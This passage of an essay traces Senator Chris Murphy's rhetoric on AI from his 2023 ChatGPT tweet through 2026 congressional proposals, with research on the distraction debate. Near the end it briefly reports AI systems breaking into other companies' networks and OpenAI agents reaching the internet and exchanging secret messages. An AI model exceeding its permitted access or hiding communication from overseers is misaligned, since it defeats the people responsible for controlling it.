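Murphy accused his critics of bullying. He thought they were trying to scare lawmakers away from regulation by mocking them for not talking like the industry. In the replies that Mitchell quotes in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, he called it "easy and fun to terminology shame policymakers on tech."

This claim was wrong about his most prominent critics. Mitchell pointed out that she wanted tech companies regulated. Venkatasubramanian had helped draft the White House's principles. Bender told The Daily Beast that "we desperately need smart regulation" of data collection, automated decisions and synthetic text and images. She also said that OpenAI would rather have policymakers worrying about "doomsday scenarios involving sentient machines."

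Murphy's vocabulary was also a mistake, because the industry profits when people take human-like terms for its products literally. His critics wanted him to stop using such terms. Leach gives examples of companies using them to describe their own products. OpenAI compares using a model to chatting with "a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence," and Google advertises agents that "show reasoning, planning, and memory." Venkatasubramanian complained that ChatGPT displayed three dots, as if it were thinking, and put out words one at a time, as if somebody were typing.

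Still, he was right that mockery could be used this way. On 28 March, Hot Air's *Senator tweets about ChatGPT. It doesn't go well* (2023) was already presenting him as someone who comments without looking into the background. Five weeks after the tweet, Grady and Castro cited the errors Mitchell had objected to in Murphy's careless warning and argued against regulation, the conclusion that Murphy feared and Mitchell opposed.

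Venkatasubramanian's suspicion about motives is weak for much the same reason as Murphy's. He couldn't name anyone behind the supposed campaign, but he guessed that its purpose was to let people ignore AI's real problems. Later in the interview, he acknowledged that it might instead be a "collective mass freakout".

There was organized advocacy that spring, much of it in the open. The Future of Life Institute published its letter under its own name, and Reuters identified the Musk Foundation as a major donor. Grady and Castro, critics of the AI-risk camp, found nearly $15 million in grants from Open Philanthropy to Yudkowsky's institute between 2016 and 2020. These facts show that people with money were promoting a belief, but not that anyone did so to keep tax audits out of the news. Murphy and Venkatasubramanian each saw an effect he disliked and assumed that somebody had intended it.

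### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The distraction argument holds that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and regulation away from present harms, whether or not the speakers intend it. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 headline by the editors of *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." Bender was still making the argument in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Even Grady and Castro use a version of it when they say exaggerated fears "crowd out" more immediate and valid ones.

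As Swoboda and colleagues set out the critics' argument, its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, the researchers asked whether it was happening, whether such talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

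Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains this better than fear does. They also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They judge the argument "largely unsupported" but accept that some trade-offs are likely. For example, cleaning biased text out of training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

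Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper isn't neutral. Its test of the critics' claim is also too strict, because any one of the four effects could be enough to cause some distraction. Newsom's bills show that present harms still got attention, but nobody knows how much they would have got without the catastrophic-risk bill.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. One group saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines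 in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later studies, how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably make people care less about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. The only hint of distraction came in the second study, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051), and the third study, with 4,800 new participants, found no such drop.

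This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias or misinformation. It is much weaker evidence about Congress, because a survey participant can call every danger serious, but a committee has limited time to divide among them. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls the question contested and says the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

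Migineishvili and colleagues read the reports of all 18 US state AI committees that had published one and recorded which risks each report mentioned. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 61 percent of the reports and misinformation in 44 percent. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals or coming into conflict with human values, although 48 percent of the research documents used for comparison did. Only 13 percent of the committee reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm.

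So in these reports, discussion of catastrophe had not displaced the ethics camp's concerns. However, a passing mention counted as much as a long discussion, and the AI-risk camp may have received more attention in the Senate than in state committees. The reports did neglect present harms in another way, by treating AI's benefits in much more depth than its risks. Eleven of the 18 committees had economic growth among their aims. The reports described benefits of AI in agriculture but no risks.

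Leach studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, where most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry. She has a related concern that a shared belief in technology as progress keeps legislators from examining its harms fairly. That belief would also be a distraction, but one that has little to do with fear of a rogue machine.

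## How did his warning compare with what other lawmakers said?

Several journalists treated Murphy's tweet as evidence about Congress as a whole. The Daily Beast said it showed that "the vast majority of our lawmakers are woefully unprepared" for AI. Vice described politicians as having just considered banning TikTok "because it uses Wi-Fi to access the internet," a joke about a House hearing the week before, where a member had asked TikTok's chief executive whether the app could access a home Wi-Fi network. Congress was actually considering a ban because TikTok's parent company is Chinese.

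One tweet and one clumsy question are weak evidence about the 535 members of Congress. Gizmodo also wrote that lawmakers of all kinds struggle to keep up with technology, but Meredith Broussard, who had described Murphy as "learning in public," thought disputes like this one gave everybody a chance to learn how AI works.

Complaints about how policymakers describe computers are much older than ChatGPT. Dugan (2023), in *Congress Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution*, traces the first mention of artificial intelligence in the Congressional Record to 1964, when Senator Hubert Humphrey admired machines that could read, remember and get better at what they did. Although he used human verbs for machines himself, Humphrey mocked laymen in policymaking for giving the same three speeches about computers. One was "sheer awe," another promised leisure and convenience, and the third was "Good-bye jobs;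 hello breadlines." Murphy gave versions of two of these in one day, expressing awe in his tweet and something close to the breadlines warning in his follow-up about outsourcing human functions.

Murphy wasn't the first person in Congress to ask about readiness for AI that month. A House Oversight subcommittee had held a hearing on the subject 18 days before his tweet. The full title of the hearing record, *Advances in AI* (2023), ends with the question "Are We Ready for a Tech Revolution?"

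### What other lawmakers said in 2023

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had published his own warning in the New York Times that January. *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (Lieu, 2023) opened with a paragraph about autonomous weapons roaming the streets, and Lieu disclosed in the next paragraph that ChatGPT had written it. He then described harms that had already happened. Facial recognition was less accurate for people with darker skin, so police might misidentify them. A Tesla's self-driving feature had apparently malfunctioned in a San Francisco tunnel and caused a crash that injured nine people, though Lieu noted that nobody had fully established the cause.

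He wanted a federal agency for AI, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. He argued that the government regulates drugs even though scientists don't fully understand how a drug will affect millions of different people. He also said Congress couldn't write a separate law for each use of AI, because his bill on police use of facial recognition alone had taken more than two years to draft. Since he didn't think Congress would create an agency from nothing, he proposed starting with a commission to design it.

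Three days after the essay, Rep. Ted Lieu introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written from a two-sentence prompt. *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Lieu's office, prints both the prompt and the resolution. The resolution supports "Congress focusing on AI" so that the technology is safe, ethical and respectful of privacy. It was a good demonstration of what ChatGPT could write, but it was nearly useless as policy because it doesn't mention any company or specific harm.

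Richard Blumenthal, Connecticut's other senator, gave a similar demonstration on 16 May, when he chaired a hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he opened by playing a recording that sounded like him. ChatGPT had written the words, and voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had generated the audio. Blumenthal then asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender.

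But his "biggest nightmare" was huge job losses, which is close to the premise Murphy had defended in March. He wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access and be legally liable for harm. He also said Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media."

Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. "I don't know the answer to that question," he said, and he proposed no remedy in his opening statement. Lindsey Graham, another Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which require a license to build, and proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for AI developers. Altman agreed at once, but IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, didn't think a new agency was necessary.

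Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, gave a simple example of a ChatGPT error. When her staff asked it for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, it directed voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street.

By the time of the hearing, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had started a push for new rules to increase accountability and transparency and reduce bias and disinformation (The Washington Times, 2023). He presented a framework in June and began a series of forums with experts and executives in September. Blumenthal and Hawley also had a framework that month. *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, from Blumenthal's office, calls it "a blueprint for a path forward."

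| Speaker (2023) | Problem | Cause | Who is responsible | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu, January | Accidents, discrimination, surveillance | AI in use without regulation | Companies and police that use it; a slow Congress | A commission, then a federal agency |
| Murphy's tweet, March | "Something is coming" | ChatGPT "decided to teach itself" | Nobody named | None, beyond an implied call to get ready |
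| Blumenthal, May | Job loss, fraud, disinformation | Technology moving faster than law | AI companies and their clients; Congress | Testing, disclosure, liability, some bans |
| Hawley, May | AI might do as much harm as the atom bomb | Technical power outrunning moral judgment | Congress and the public | None in his opening statement |
| Graham, May | People harmed by AI may have no protection | No statute or agency for AI | The companies that build it | An agency that issues and revokes licenses |

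Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, came closest to Murphy's "We aren't ready." He said that Congress was "not designed" for rapid technological change, and that the founders had created the Senate to slow things down. Murphy had not said why we weren't ready. Durbin's explanation implies that better-informed senators wouldn't be enough to fix the problem.

### Why did Murphy get the strongest correction?

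Other lawmakers also described AI in human terms. Lieu wrote that AI "thinks exponentially faster than humans," and that August he told TIME it would soon be like a supersonic jet engine "with a personality." At the May hearing, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Blumenthal called ChatGPT "a convincing liar," though he added that the usual word was "hallucinations." Calling it a liar implies that it intends to deceive.

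A few minutes later, Altman mildly corrected Blumenthal, telling him to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature," and adding that the two were easy to confuse. In his written testimony, Altman put quotation marks around "understand" when describing what the models do with a user's question. Murphy's critics had wanted him to make this distinction. It was also convenient for OpenAI, since Altman went on to say that people have a great deal of control over how they use the tool.

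Blumenthal also made a mistake that was arguably as bad as Murphy's. He read aloud an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, though the statement was about human extinction. Altman replied with a forecast about jobs.

Nobody seems to have explained why Murphy was criticized so much more than his colleagues, so any answer is an inference. The most likely reason is that his whole argument depended on human-like words. Lieu's essay would still have the Tesla crash, the facial recognition and the proposed agency if the sentence containing "thinks" were cut, but Murphy's tweet would have little left except the warning without "taught itself" and "decided." Unlike Hawley, who asked a question about the atom bomb, Murphy also made a factual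 claim about how a particular product had learned chemistry, which researchers could check against what they knew about training.

The setting probably mattered as well, because anyone on Twitter could answer Murphy within minutes, whereas a senator at a hearing hears mainly from the witnesses. His timing was also unlucky, because GPT-4 had been out for less than two weeks and researchers such as Timnit Gebru were already tired of countering hype.

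The comparison with Lieu and Blumenthal weakens Murphy's claim that his critics wanted to scare lawmakers away from regulation, because both were asking for far more regulation than he was. The articles in The Daily Beast, Vice and Gizmodo that criticized Murphy's wording didn't mention Lieu's use of "thinks," which The New York Times had printed two months earlier.

### From the machine to the companies

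Two years after his ChatGPT warning, Murphy was talking about AI executives. In March 2025 he went to Silicon Valley and met leading AI companies, venture capitalists, whistleblowers and academics. An aide told Axios that the companies' and investors' one clear message to him was that everything was worth it to win against China. He came home skeptical, and the aide said he wanted Congress "to be more prepared."

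In June he published an essay on Substack that accused the industry of a "fraud" on the public and on "gullible political leaders." According to Sen. Chris Murphy's office, he wrote that Google, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to release "job-killing AGI" before their competitors. He expected that there would be too few new jobs to replace the old ones, and that companies would send many of the new ones to countries with cheaper labor. He also wrote that every executive he met had "admitted that they had built a machine that they could not understand or control."

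That last line makes the same point as the 2023 tweet but includes the people who made the technology. In the essay, the makers built the machine, don't understand it and are selling it anyway. Unlike the tweet, the essay has all four parts of a frame in Entman's sense, although the remedy was still vague, with Murphy calling for "government policy and intervention" to limit job losses and protect consumers.

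The essay is stronger on China than on jobs. Murphy pointed out that China issued some of the world's earliest AI rules between 2021 and 2023 and still produced a leading model, DeepSeek. This is good evidence that regulation and innovation can coexist, although it doesn't show what a particular American rule would cost. He supported his prediction of "massive and devastating" job losses by appealing to "common sense."

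He made much the same case in a speech to students in Paris that year, which his office covered in *Murphy Delivers Speech on Dangers of Unregulated AI During CODEL to Europe*. The speech also shows what he meant by damage to culture. He worried about fake video and audio and about young people whose "robot friends replace real friends." He granted that AI would speed up medical advances and make production cheaper. He also called the Trump administration "fully captured by the AI industry."

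In August 2025 Perrigo called Murphy a key voice on an issue that few in Congress discussed. Murphy told the magazine that taking the threat to jobs seriously would be "good politics for whichever party" did it. Axios had already mentioned his possible presidential ambitions for 2028. These political incentives give him a reason to state his forecast with more confidence than the evidence supports, though they don't make it false.

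### "Guys wake the f up"

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI to run a large spying campaign with little human help, and said a Chinese state-sponsored group was highly likely to be responsible. In a social media post quoted by Common Dreams, Murphy responded, "Guys wake the f up," and warned that "this is going to destroy us—sooner than we think" unless the country made AI regulation a priority "tomorrow."

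Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture," meaning companies that want rules written to suit themselves. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes him as saying that Anthropic was using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence." The Stack added that Murphy "has previous when it comes to misunderstanding AI hype." The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* also reports the exchange and says David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation against Anthropic. Meta gave away its Llama models, so restrictions on open models could have hurt LeCun's employer.

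LeCun was right that Murphy had taken a company's account of events at face value. That was odd, because five months earlier Murphy had dismissed the industry's talk of ethical AI as "whitewash" and had named Anthropic in the same passage. Security specialists complained that the report gave no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as domain names and file signatures, that other organizations could have used to check their own networks. Outsiders couldn't verify much of the report without them.

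But Murphy had been demanding regulation all year, so "played" wrongly suggests that the report changed his mind. Later events have also undercut the doubts about what AI could do. Dan Tentler, head of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get so much out of models that frustrated everyone else. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their own systems had broken into other companies' networks, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

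Other members of Congress responded to the same report more carefully, writing letters in which they took the danger seriously but did not predict anyone's destruction. In a letter of 26 November 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic to testify at a hearing in December. Hassan and Ernst (2025), a Democratic and a Republican senator, wrote to the National Cyber Director about an attack on 30 organizations and attributed the details to Anthropic.

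Murphy's post also went further than his 2023 follow-up, in which he denied that he was talking about AI "destroying humanity." In the later post, he may have meant only that cyberattacks would ruin the country. As in 2023, readers had to guess what he meant, but this time he said what he wanted done.

His next statement was more specific. In the spring of 2026, he and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which was meant to stop states from regulating AI, partly by withholding federal funds. In *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium* (2026), published by his office, Murphy blamed Trump for protecting "his billionaire buddies in the AI industry." The harms he listed were lost jobs, children addicted to chatbots, higher utility bills and loneliness. Lieu was among the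 sponsors of the House version.

Over three years, Murphy had gone from blaming a chatbot to blaming its makers, and then the president who shielded them. His remedy had become a modest bill that would let the states act while Congress decided what to do.

### Autumn 2026

By September 2026, warnings like Murphy's were common in the Senate. Chris Coons of Delaware had said at the 2023 hearing that Congress couldn't afford to be as late on AI as it had been on social media. When a CNN host asked him in 2026 whether the country had sleepwalked into a crisis, he replied that it was running toward one, according to Raw Story's *'Cannot afford to miss this moment'* (2026). Ruben Gallego of Arizona warned of a "monster on the loose." Blog for Arizona's *Gallego Warns AI Could Become ‘Monster on the Loose’* (2026), a post on a liberal site, summarizes his message as a warning that the worst risks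 are arriving faster than Congress is prepared to confront them. That is close to what Murphy tweeted, except that Murphy also made a claim about chemistry.

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, went furthest. On 3 September, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, making Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They unveiled the legislation on 23 September, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty."

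In their announcement, Sanders and Casar often described AI in human terms. They wrote that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI "figured out" how to reach the internet and sent one another secret messages, including "We should obey collective." These verbs are easier to defend than Murphy's "decided," because they describe what agents did while running, and investigators had the messages. Sanders and Casar also blamed "Big Tech oligarchs" throughout, so they did not present the machines as solely responsible.

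Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence by what a system can do, which avoids the question of what machines want. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test is much broader than the announcement, which refers to systems that "surpass" human intelligence. Companies might already be selling models that meet this test, depending on how a regulator reads "broad range."

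Sanders was one of many lawmakers proposing AI laws. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills in the two chambers, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. But in late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only step Congress could plausibly take before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on the electricity costs of AI.

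Congress had passed some narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But as of early December 2026, it had passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI, and the agency that Lieu proposed in January 2023 and Graham in May did not exist. California had passed a law on safety disclosures by large AI companies, the kind of state rule that Trump's order was meant to discourage. Murphy's "We aren't ready" was still a fair description of federal law more than three and a half years after he wrote it.

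Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but were not authorized to use the more advanced tools at the center of the debate, according to McDaniel's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). On 20 November, the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress.
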